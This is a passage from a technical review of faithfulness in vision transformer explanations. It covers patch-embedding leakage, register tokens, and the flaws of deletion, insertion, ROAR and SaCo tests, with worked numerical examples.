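A small advantage can arise without leakage, because a bird's wing colour helps to predict its head colour. Aniraj and colleagues therefore ran each part through the network separately, so that nothing from the rest of the bird could enter its embedding, and the advantage rose to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where wearing a hat does little to predict smiling, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. But for MAE, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches, separating the parts of birds raised the advantage only from 0.033 to 0.040.

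They also tried chest X-rays with RAD-DINO, a ViT trained on such images. Averaged over ten findings, the region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the radiologist's outline of it in 53% of cases with ordinary embeddings and 62% with separated ones. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the figure rose from 40% to 90%, but every pneumothorax score they report is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very few test cases.

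### The isolation audit

A linear probe shows what an embedding contains, but a classifier may use little of it. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on leaked information. They audited five that attribute their decisions to image regions: ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and a prototype classifier by Zhu and colleagues. To isolate a region, they deleted all other patch tokens from the sequence, so only the region's own patches and the class token went through the whole network. The classifier then combined the evidence from its regions by its usual rule. If the evidence attributed to a region, such as a wing, came from that region, isolating it would change the result little.

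| Classifier | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

The five classifiers lost between 33 and 82 percentage points. SOP, which already encodes its groups of patches separately, lost 5.

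Some of the loss could arise because the models never saw fragments of images during training. To account for this, the last column shows accuracy after the final layers were retrained on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer then comes within 4 points of its original accuracy, so its design can work without the leaked evidence, even though the trained model relied on it. The others recover less. ProtoViT's accuracy falls so far partly because its regions are small, together covering only 16% of the image. With larger parts as its regions, it reached 44.8% after retraining. Tomczyk and colleagues caution that the size of a drop does not measure how much of the decision depends on leaked evidence.

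They also measured leakage by painting over pixels. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a classifier credits to region $n$ of the intact image. Let $a_n$ be the evidence it credits to the region when everything else is painted over, and $r_n$ the evidence it still credits when only the region itself is painted over. They define

$$\text{cross-part conflation}=\frac{\sum_n|a_n-e_n|}{\sum_n|e_n|},\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n|r_n|}{\sum_n|e_n|}.$$

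Conflation measures how much a region's evidence changes when the rest of the image is removed, and retained evidence measures how much is left when the region is removed. In the illustrated examples, existing models kept 75 to 95% of a part's evidence after the part was removed. Averaged over 200 images, the five classifiers kept 66 to 86% when the region was painted over with the image's mean colour.

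Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the retained evidence must come from the rest of the image, but their figures don't fully support this. ProtoViT kept 82.5% of a region's evidence when the region was removed, but the evidence changed by only 9.8% when everything else was removed. It should have changed far more if most of it came from elsewhere. Either the region and its surroundings carry the same evidence, so that one can replace the other, or much of the score is a baseline that almost any content would receive. Conflation, the change after removing everything else, is therefore the safer measure of leakage. With mean-colour paint, it ranged from 10% for ProtoViT to 49% for ProtoPNet.

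### A classifier built from isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues then built IsoPartFormer, which prevents this leakage by design. It crops the photograph to the object and divides the object into six parts, which it learns to find without part labels. Each part goes through the ViT alone. Since some evidence lies in combinations, such as a black head with a red wing, the model also runs each of the 15 pairs of parts through the last four layers together. The score for class $c$ is a sum over parts $k$ and pairs $(u,v)$,

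$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{(u,v)}z_c^{(uv)},$$

where each term measures how closely a part or pair resembles a learned prototype of the class. Once the parts are fixed, pixels outside a part can't change its term, so conflation is exactly zero.

The explanation also predicts the effect of removing a part. The rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. A fairer comparison uses the same model with ordinary attention between parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over the pixels instead of deleting the tokens, the correlation was 0.90 with isolation and 0.31 with ordinary attention. Both versions used the same parts, prototypes and training losses, so this is good evidence that leakage made the explanations unfaithful.

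Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on the three main datasets, compared with the same model under full attention. The complete system needs about 3.5 times the computation of an ordinary classifier with the same backbone, mostly to find the object and its parts. That step uses the whole image, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the system finds the parts again after each edit, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.62, and moving the bird onto the background of another photograph changes the prediction for 21.5% of images.

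### Does the result carry over to post-hoc explanations?

All the classifiers in the audit have built-in explanations. A post-hoc method doesn't change the model, so there is no accuracy loss for isolation to measure. The audit applies to such methods only by inference. A concept method that uses a patch's late embedding to name what the patch shows also assumes that the information in the embedding came from that patch.

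*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) provides more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead used AttnLRP to trace the activation back to the input. In a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text, a feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. The activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only when there was also a frowning face.

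Inserting patches into a blank image confirmed the general pattern. The patches that AttnLRP ranked highest restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature had been most active. In a manual inspection of 100 features per layer, mismatches between where a feature was active and where its evidence was were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. So most features still appeared roughly where their evidence was, even late in the network. This is less alarming than the audit, but a person decided what counted as a mismatch, and a feature in the right place may still depend partly on context.

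### Background patches that store information about the whole image

Some patch embeddings lose almost all information about their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch embeddings in the largest DINOv2 model, another ViT trained without labels, are roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm embeddings mostly occur in plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

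Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single embeddings. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly for 22.8% of high-norm embeddings, against 41.7% of ordinary ones, and the patch's pixels were also harder to reconstruct from high-norm embeddings. But a classifier given one high-norm embedding identified the bird species in 84.9% of CUB images, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary patch embedding and 91.3% for the class token. The model had apparently used the embeddings of patches that contained little information to store information about the whole image.

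"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches, and their attention maps were much cleaner. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in one CLIP model to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the high-norm patches anywhere in the image, and the class token's attention followed. They could also move the high norms into a blank extra token without retraining, and accuracy held steady, whereas switching the neurons off reduced it by about 20%. The network needs the stored information, but where it is stored matters little, so a bright spot in an attention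 map may mark a patch that is used for storage and contains no visual evidence.

Ma and colleagues looked for the source of the stored information in a large DINOv2 model. The background patches that later attracted the most attention first gave unusually high attention to the class token, reaching 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate on them a little later. When Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the average norm of those background patches fell by 76%, from 523 to 124. Ordinary background patches had norms of about 50, so attention to the class token explains most of the difference in norm but not all of it.

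Darcet and colleagues saw high norms only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found them in several small models of other families. High-norm embeddings also don't always store information about the whole image. In PVT, which merges patches between stages, they were worse than ordinary embeddings for classifying the image. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in image-generating transformers, the registers with the highest norms carried almost no information about the class, while others carried a lot.

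Much of the leakage also remains in models with registers. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch whose final embedding is most similar to the class token lies inside the labelled box around the object. It did so 42.7% of the time in a standard ViT and 41.5% in one with registers, compared with 68.4% in ResNet, a convolutional network. The registers had removed the high norms, but the patch most similar to the class token was still usually in the background.

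In an audit by Tomczyk and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues' classifier, using a very large backbone, identified 90% of birds from the background patches alone and only 9.3% from the foreground alone. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the network keeps its class evidence in background tokens. But the classifier itself determines which patches count as background, and it probably included much of the bird. If the patches had excluded the bird, their tokens couldn't have absorbed any information from it, and scenery alone is unlikely to distinguish 200 species.

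### Which embeddings can affect the prediction?

Even a perfectly local embedding can't explain a prediction if the classifier doesn't use it. When the classifier uses only the class token, the final patch embeddings can't affect the prediction, because the last attention step uses the embeddings from the previous layer. An experiment that deletes a concept from the patch embeddings to see whether the prediction changes must therefore delete it before the last attention step.

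The final embeddings can still be informative about the prediction, because they are computed from the same earlier embeddings as the class token. A linear classifier might recover the predicted class from them almost perfectly. But that would only show a correlation, which can point to the wrong patches. Shi and colleagues studied a ViT that predicts from the class token, and ranked each image's patches by how closely their final embeddings resembled that token. Removing the top half of the patches from the input image did not reduce accuracy, but removing the lowest-ranked patches reduced it sharply, by up to 60% when they removed 70% of the patches.

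Patch embeddings from one layer earlier can influence the prediction, but their influence may be small. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and \[CLS\] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split what the last attention step gives the class token into a part from patches and a part from registers. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, the patches' part closely matched the total. In the largest version, the registers' part dominated. For one image with a convincing attention map, the patches' part had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the total, so the two vectors were practically unrelated. The largest model without registers had a similar problem, because its class token had nearly reached its final state before the last layer. In such models the patches must have had most of their influence earlier, so it matters which layer's embeddings a method like PACE uses.

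Models that average their patches work differently. Swin and PVT have no class token, and their classifiers read the mean of the $N$ final patch embeddings. If $z^{(j)}$ is the final embedding of patch $j$ and the classifier is linear, with weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, the score for class $c$ is

$$y_c=b_c+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_c\cdot z^{(j)} .$$

Here every final patch embedding affects the prediction, and the formula gives the exact contribution of each position, but not of each patch's pixels. If the embedding at a water patch is 72% bird, most of that position's contribution to "waterbird" may come from the bird, but a heatmap of the exact contributions would highlight the water patch.

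With the same backbone weights, the final patch embeddings can affect one classifier's predictions but not another's. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers for DINOv2 that take the class token and the average of the final patch embeddings as input. Those embeddings affect the classifiers' predictions, but they would have no effect on a classifier that used only the class token.

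## What does removing patches reveal about an explanation?

If a heatmap marks the water as the reason for the prediction "waterbird", the obvious check is to remove the water from the photograph and run the model again. Leakage between patches doesn't affect this check, because information about the water can't leak into the embeddings of other patches if the network never receives those pixels. However, removing the water always leaves something else in its place, and the model responds to that as well.

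### Deletion and insertion

The standard tests remove patches in the order of their heatmap scores. The tester replaces the highest-scoring patch with a blank one, records the probability of the class the model originally predicted, replaces the second patch as well, and continues until the whole image is blank. The average of the recorded probabilities approximates the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{MIF}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(\hat y\mid x^{(k)}),$$

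where $N$ is the number of patches and $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring patches. MIF stands for "most important first". It should be low, since removing the patches that matter should make the probability collapse early. Starting from the bottom of the ranking gives LIF, "least important first", which should be high.

Many papers call the first test deletion and pair it with insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds patches from the top of the ranking. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines both for single pixels. Insertion is essentially LIF in reverse. If an image has 196 patches, adding the top 50 to a blank image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 146 from the original. Su and Luo subtract the MIF area from the LIF area to get a single number, which they call faithfulness.

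Suppose an image has four patches, showing a bill, a wing, water and sky. The model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 on a blank image, and the bill adds 0.4, the wing 0.3, the water 0.1 and the sky nothing. One heatmap ranks the patches correctly, and another swaps the bill and the sky.

| Probability after removing | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct map, most important first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
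| Correct map, least important first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| Swapped map, most important first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Swapped map, least important first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The correct map scores 0.35 and the swapped one −0.25. A random ranking scores zero on average, because its reverse is just as random.

The highest possible score on this image is 0.35, and that maximum depends on the model. If each of the four patches added 0.2, every ranking would score zero, even one from an accurate map. A low score can therefore mean that the map is bad or that the evidence is spread evenly. The test also uses only the order of the patches' scores, so a map that gives the bill 97% of the credit gets the same 0.35 as one that gives it half. The measure of Wu and colleagues tries to account for this difference.

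### What BiCAM's lead amounts to

Su and Luo ran this test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a ViT-Base, which splits each image into 196 patches. They set the patches to zero one by one and averaged the results over five random seeds. AGCAM is an earlier method that combines attention with class gradients.

| Method | LIF (higher is better) | MIF (lower is better) | Difference |
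|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.27 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.37 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.38 |

Rollout is well behind in both columns, as expected of a method that ignores the class. BiCAM leads AGCAM by only 0.013, and all of that lead comes from LIF. AGCAM is slightly better at finding the patches whose removal lowers the probability most, so these results give little reason to prefer BiCAM for identifying what drove a prediction. BiCAM's advantage on LIF fits its design. Because it keeps negative scores, the LIF test first removes patches that oppose the class, which should keep the probability up.

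Su and Luo report that BiCAM's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage could still be small, and the order of the methods might change if patches were blanked differently. Even "set to zero" can describe two tests, because zero is black in a raw image but roughly the average colour if the software has already centred the pixel values.

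The score also depends on BiCAM's own settings. On a dataset of everyday scenes, it was 0.447 with no softening of the attention weights, 0.463 at the chosen temperature of 2, and 0.490 at a temperature of 3. That range is wider than BiCAM's lead of 0.036 over AGCAM on the same data. Softening produces weights that the network never used, so in this case a map scores better on the removal test by moving away from the network's actual computation.

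Large reversals deserve more trust. When Shi and colleagues removed the patches most similar to the class token, ViT-Base's accuracy rose by up to 1.2% instead of falling. A different replacement colour seems unlikely to make that similarity a good guide to a patch's influence.

### A partly blanked image is a strange image

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in probability may come from the squares themselves and not from the loss of what they cover. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches in a picture of a flatworm. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, then predicted classes like "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", regardless of which patches were missing. When they blacked out a random half of the patches across ImageNet,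 its predictions became concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". They call this effect missingness bias.

Both tests blank the same number of patches at each step, so subtracting MIF from LIF cancels effects that depend only on that number, but not effects that depend on where the blanks are. For example, one map may scatter the blanks across the image in a checkered pattern, while another may group them in a compact region.

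The bias also affects ViTs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumour" from a complete scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. In a model like this, blanking harmless tissue lowers the tumour score, so a removal test wrongly treats that tissue as evidence of a tumour.

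The bias is measured as the divergence between the model's class frequencies on blanked and on complete images. This somewhat overstates the bias, since a scan should look healthier when a black square hides its tumour. But the bias persisted when the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, were left visible, so hidden tumours probably don't explain all of it.

### What to put in the hole

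The simplest remedy is a less jarring replacement, such as the average colour of the dataset or a blurred copy of the missing region. But changing the replacement also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model's score is twice the brightness of patch A plus the brightness of patch B, where A has brightness 0.6 and B has 0.9. Blacking out A lowers the score by 1.2 and blacking out B lowers it by 0.9, so A matters more. Replacing them with a mid-grey of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.4, so B matters more. Both results are correct because the first is measured relative to black and the second relative to grey.

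Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that even for linear models, the best ranking of inputs depends on what replaces the removed ones. With zeros, it depends on each weight times its input, while with added noise it depends on the weights alone. They then tested nine replacements on a ViT, using 6,000 explanations. Under deletion, the ranking of attribution methods changed with the replacement about as much as it did for a ResNet-50. Under insertion, the ranking was somewhat more stable, though less stable than on the ResNet. When they ranked methods on the ResNet by the difference between the two areas, LIF − MIF, the ranking still depended on which of ten replacements they used.

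They also found that replacements removing more information pushed the image further from the training data, while gentler ones left information behind. For example, Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the class of photographs they had blurred completely.

Picard and colleagues also found that, on the ResNet, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. If the same holds for ViTs, BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from insertion, the less reliable of the two scores.

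Inpainting, where a generative model fills the hole with something realistic, can make a faithful explanation fail the test. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the tester removes it, the inpainting model paints in more snow, so the prediction doesn't change and the map fails. Inpainting therefore works best when the classifier ignores the background, and whether it does is often what the tester is trying to find out. They propose computing, for each network, an image that produces near-zero activations just before the final layer, and filling holes from that image. This reduced the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

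Reporting results for several patch replacements takes less work, and some recent papers do this. Schinagl and colleagues average over black, mean colour and blur. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a network that isn't a transformer, chose mean colour in advance for its main test and then repeated the comparison with blur. Separate results are more useful than an average, which can hide a finding that reverses when the replacement changes.

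### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train on blanked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't supply. The procedure requires training a new network for each explanation method and removal level, and the original benchmark repeated each training run five times.

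The bigger drawback is that ROAR tests a different network. Suppose the original classifier relied only on water. A faithful map would mark the water as important, so ROAR would remove it. If the new network then learned to recognise the bird, accuracy would barely fall, and the map would score poorly despite being right about the original classifier.

ROAR can also reward changes to a heatmap that add no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons on three image datasets. The shape of the removed regions seems to be the reason. On the bird photographs of CUB, removing half of the pixels at random left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random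 rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%, though neither mask used any information about the model. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant that avoids about 99% of the retraining computation according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). Song and colleagues used only ResNets, but the effect comes largely from the structure of photographs, so it probably isn't limited to those networks.

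### Dropping the tokens

Convolutional filters slide over a complete grid of pixels, so a convolutional network needs something, such as a replacement colour, in place of the removed patches. A ViT can leave those patches out because attention works on a set of tokens of any size. Jain and colleagues cut the image into patches, add the position vectors as usual, and then delete the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

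They compared a small ViT with a ResNet-50 of similar size. As they removed patches, the ViT mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class, and its predictions stayed spread across the classes. Blacking out patches also did less damage to the ViT than to the ResNet, though more than dropping tokens did. The objection to Su and Luo's zeroed patches is therefore weaker, but it still applies.

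Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. Retraining greatly changed how the ResNet behaved on incomplete images but hardly changed the ViT. They conclude that ViTs don't need ROAR-style retraining, so the tester can examine the original model. This is good evidence for ImageNet classifiers, and dropping tokens seems the best default among these remedies.

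Dropping patches may work less well elsewhere. On one of three medical image collections, Sridhar and colleagues found that hiding patches with attention masks, which is close to dropping them, lowered the measured bias only from 0.170 to 0.150, while filling them with the mean colour lowered it to 0.097. Their own method lowered it to 0.009 by adjusting the model's output scores with a linear formula, fitted so that predictions on blanked images match those on complete ones. But the formula pushes predictions towards "tumour" even when the tumour is among the missing patches, and the resulting explanation describes the adjusted model rather than the original.

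How a patch is removed can also reverse the result. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) removes tokens inside the network by setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero. In the earlier three-patch example, dropping the first patch before the softmax raised the score from 0.16 to 0.25. Setting its weight to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged lowers the score to 0.10, so the patch opposes the class in the first test but supports it in the second. In later layers, zeroing a column also removes information the token has gathered from the rest of the image, so the result no longer describes the patch alone.

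### Maps made to pass the test

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, one could search for the map that scores best on them. Schinagl and colleagues train a network called AHA to do this. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation and train directly on the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. The table shows some of their ImageNet results for a ViT-Base. "Average drop" is a different test that dims each pixel according to the map and measures how far the class score falls.

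| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Average drop (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 84.3 | 0.01 |
| ViT-CX | 0.40 | 12.5 | 0.86 |
| MDA | 0.46 | 48.7 | 13.65 |
| AHA | 0.47 | 15.9 | 0.02 |
| TIS | 0.50 | 11.2 | 1.17 |
| AHA, refined on each image | 0.53 | 12.5 | 0.55 |

MDA, which searches for the best order separately for each image, beats ViT-CX on the first measure and does far worse on the second, though both are supposed to measure faithfulness. The four highest scores in the first column belong to methods that remove parts of the image while building or learning their maps, so a removal test favours them. Grad-CAM located objects well on ViT-Base in the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, but it comes last here, where the task is to rank all the patches by influence.

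Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show how badly such optimisation can fail. They searched for soft masks that retain only a set share of the image while keeping the class score high. On DeiT-Small, a small ViT, the resulting maps reached an insertion area of 0.844, against at most 0.596 for five existing methods. When they applied the same procedure to an all-black image, the model still predicted the requested class in 99.5% of cases. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the pattern of the mask must have triggered the prediction.

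A version that blocks updates pushing the internal activations away from their original values cut this rate to 0.1% and still had an insertion area of 0.609. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the unrestricted maps reach the prediction by another internal route. They have direct evidence for convolutional networks. After they switched off the channels that had supported the original prediction, the unrestricted maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, while the other methods in their main comparison kept 36 to 46%. On the ViT, masking the supporting patch tokens didn't separate the methods (45% for the unrestricted maps, 47% for AttnLRP), so the evidence there comes mainly from the black images.

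### When two patches carry the same evidence

All of these tests are unreliable when evidence is redundant, as with the bird that has water on both sides. That image can be divided into four patches: left water, right water, bird and sky. If the probability of "waterbird" is 0.9 when at least one water patch is visible and 0.1 otherwise, a map built from single removals scores both water patches zero, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

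Removing patches cumulatively helps only for some rankings. A map with both water patches at the top scores 0.4 on LIF − MIF. A map with the left patch at the top and the right patch at the bottom scores zero, the same as a random ranking on average, although the left patch alone is enough for the prediction. ROAR has the same difficulty because, as its original paper notes, accuracy may not fall until all of the redundant inputs are gone.

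Shapley values handle this case better. The left patch adds 0.8 in the half of the arrival orders where it comes before the right one, and nothing in the rest. Each water patch therefore gets 0.4, and the two values add up to the full effect.

The average hides what kind of case it is, however. If the model needed both water patches and either one alone were useless, each would again get 0.4. The two cases call for opposite advice to someone who wants to change the prediction, since in one it is enough to cover a single patch and in the other it isn't. An interaction term tells them apart. With $v(S)$ as the probability when only the patches in $S$ are visible, it is

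$$v(\{L,R\})-v(\{L\})-v(\{R\})+v(\varnothing),$$

which is −0.8 when either patch is enough and +0.8 when the model needs both. But 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and the interaction of a pair can change with whatever else is visible.

Even ordinary Shapley values usually take hundreds of model runs per image, according to *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025). The values also depend on how the tester removes patches in those runs. Yoshikawa and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by training a ViT to output patch scores together with its prediction. They then add the resulting change in weights to other ViTs that started from the same pretrained model. Explanations then take little computation, but the method alters the model, so it can't explain predictions that the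 unaltered model has already made.

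## Can the tests tell a real explanation from a random one?

A heatmap of random numbers contains no information about the model, so it should do poorly on a test of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues tested random heatmaps on four common metrics that remove pixels cumulatively in order of their heatmap scores. The random heatmaps did about as well as several published methods. On some metrics they did better than even the method by Chefer and colleagues that combines gradients with relevance.

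### Why random heatmaps can score well

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a linnet, a small finch. They removed its pixels 10% at a time, following maps made with Chefer and colleagues' method, last-layer attention or random numbers. With every map, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and the drop stayed above 0.9 after that. A metric that averages the drop over the ten steps therefore gives each map at least 0.72, and only the first two steps can separate a good map from a random one.

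Cumulative removal also never tests most pixels on their own. The lowest-ranked pixels disappear when almost nothing else is left, so removing them can't change much, whatever they show.

The random map probably had an unfair advantage too. Wu and colleagues drew a separate random number for each pixel, so deleting the highest-scoring 10% removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch. A map with one score per patch instead removes about 20 of the 196 patches and leaves the rest intact, and ViTs remain fairly accurate when patches are missing.

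This would also explain why Integrated Gradients scored best on the three metrics that reward a fast collapse and worst on the one that rewards a slow collapse. The method averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which produces speckled, pixel-level maps. Any map that scatters damage across the whole image should score the same way, whether or not it is faithful. A map with one random number per patch would be a fairer baseline.

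### Removing one group at a time

Wu and colleagues' alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), avoids cumulative removal:

1. Sort the pixels by heatmap score and cut them into $K$ groups of equal size.
2. Add up the scores in each group $i$ to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and record the drop $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class.
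4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, add the difference between their scores to a running total. Otherwise subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups numbered from the highest score to the lowest, this gives

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } d_i\ge d_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

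Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one separately lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A map with every pair in the right order gets 1, and one with every pair reversed gets −1. A random map is as likely to order each pair wrongly as correctly, so its expected result is zero.

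Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten methods on three ViTs (ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets, and most real methods scored above zero. SaCo's rankings of individual images correlated at 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older metrics, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. SaCo therefore measures something different from the older metrics, but a low correlation with flawed metrics doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

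Adding gradients to attention maps raised their SaCo scores on ImageNet more than combining attention across all layers did. Last-layer attention without gradients scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised this to 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer alone raised it to 0.38, and using both gradients and all layers gave 0.46.

### Where SaCo falls short

The number of groups changes the results considerably. The table gives the ImageNet scores, averaged over the three ViTs. ATTCAT combines attention with class gradients, and Partial LRP is an early form of relevance propagation for attention heads.

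| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention with gradients, all layers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Gradients with relevance | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
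| CP-LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Original LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ATTCAT ranks sixth with 5 groups and second with 20, where it almost matches the top method. The top method stays the same throughout. Each removal covers an area equal to about 39 patches with 5 groups and about 10 with 20. Neither group count is correct, so a comparison should report results for several.

CP-LRP scores about the same as random numbers, although You and colleagues found a moderate correlation between its scores and the effect of removing words from short film reviews. The maps may be that poor on ViTs, or the test may be underrating them. Relevance propagation can produce speckled, pixel-level maps, which would make each group of pixels a set of dots spread across the image. Removing any group would then affect the prediction by a similar amount, and even a map with accurate totals for each patch could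 score near zero. Averaging the scores within each patch before the test would show whether the maps or the test is at fault.

SaCo was also supposed to test the size of a heatmap's scores, which deletion curves don't measure, but it does so only when the map puts some groups in the wrong order. Any map with the groups in the right order gets a perfect 1, however its scores are distributed among them. SaCo also doesn't account for how much the drops differ, so a pair of drops of 0.101 and 0.100 counts the same as a pair of 0.9 and 0.1.

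When a map contains mistakes, changing its contrast changes its SaCo. If each group in the earlier example is a single pixel, squaring the scores turns 6, 3 and 1 into 36, 9 and 1. The order and the mistake are unchanged, but SaCo rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because the mistake now accounts for a smaller share of the total difference.

Redundant evidence is a worse problem. In the example of the bird with water on both sides, either side is enough for the prediction. If each of the four patches is its own group, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all the drops are zero. SaCo counts ties as successes, so it gives every map a 1, including a random one. Exact ties are rare in a real network, but the score would then depend on tiny and possibly meaningless differences. SaCo also fills removed patches only with the image's mean, so its rankings may depend on that choice, as Picard and colleagues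 found for deletion rankings.

### When every method scores close to zero

Faithfulness Correlation, another common metric, removes random sets of pixels instead of following the heatmap's order. It measures the correlation, over many sets, between the drop in the class score and the sum of the heatmap's scores for the removed pixels. A random heatmap should therefore score about zero.

Nishankar and colleagues computed this metric for 118 combinations of network and method when they tested HiLRP. Every average fell between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. They concluded that the metric is indistinguishable from noise, and suggested that modern ViTs are so robust to masking that removing an important region often barely changes the output.

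Their comparison slightly overstates the case. Scores vary so much between images that a score for one image is nearly useless, but an average over 100 images varies only a tenth as much, with a standard error of about 0.023. The highest average would then be 3.7 standard errors above zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance even in 118 attempts. The metric probably detects something in a few cases, but far too little to rank the methods.

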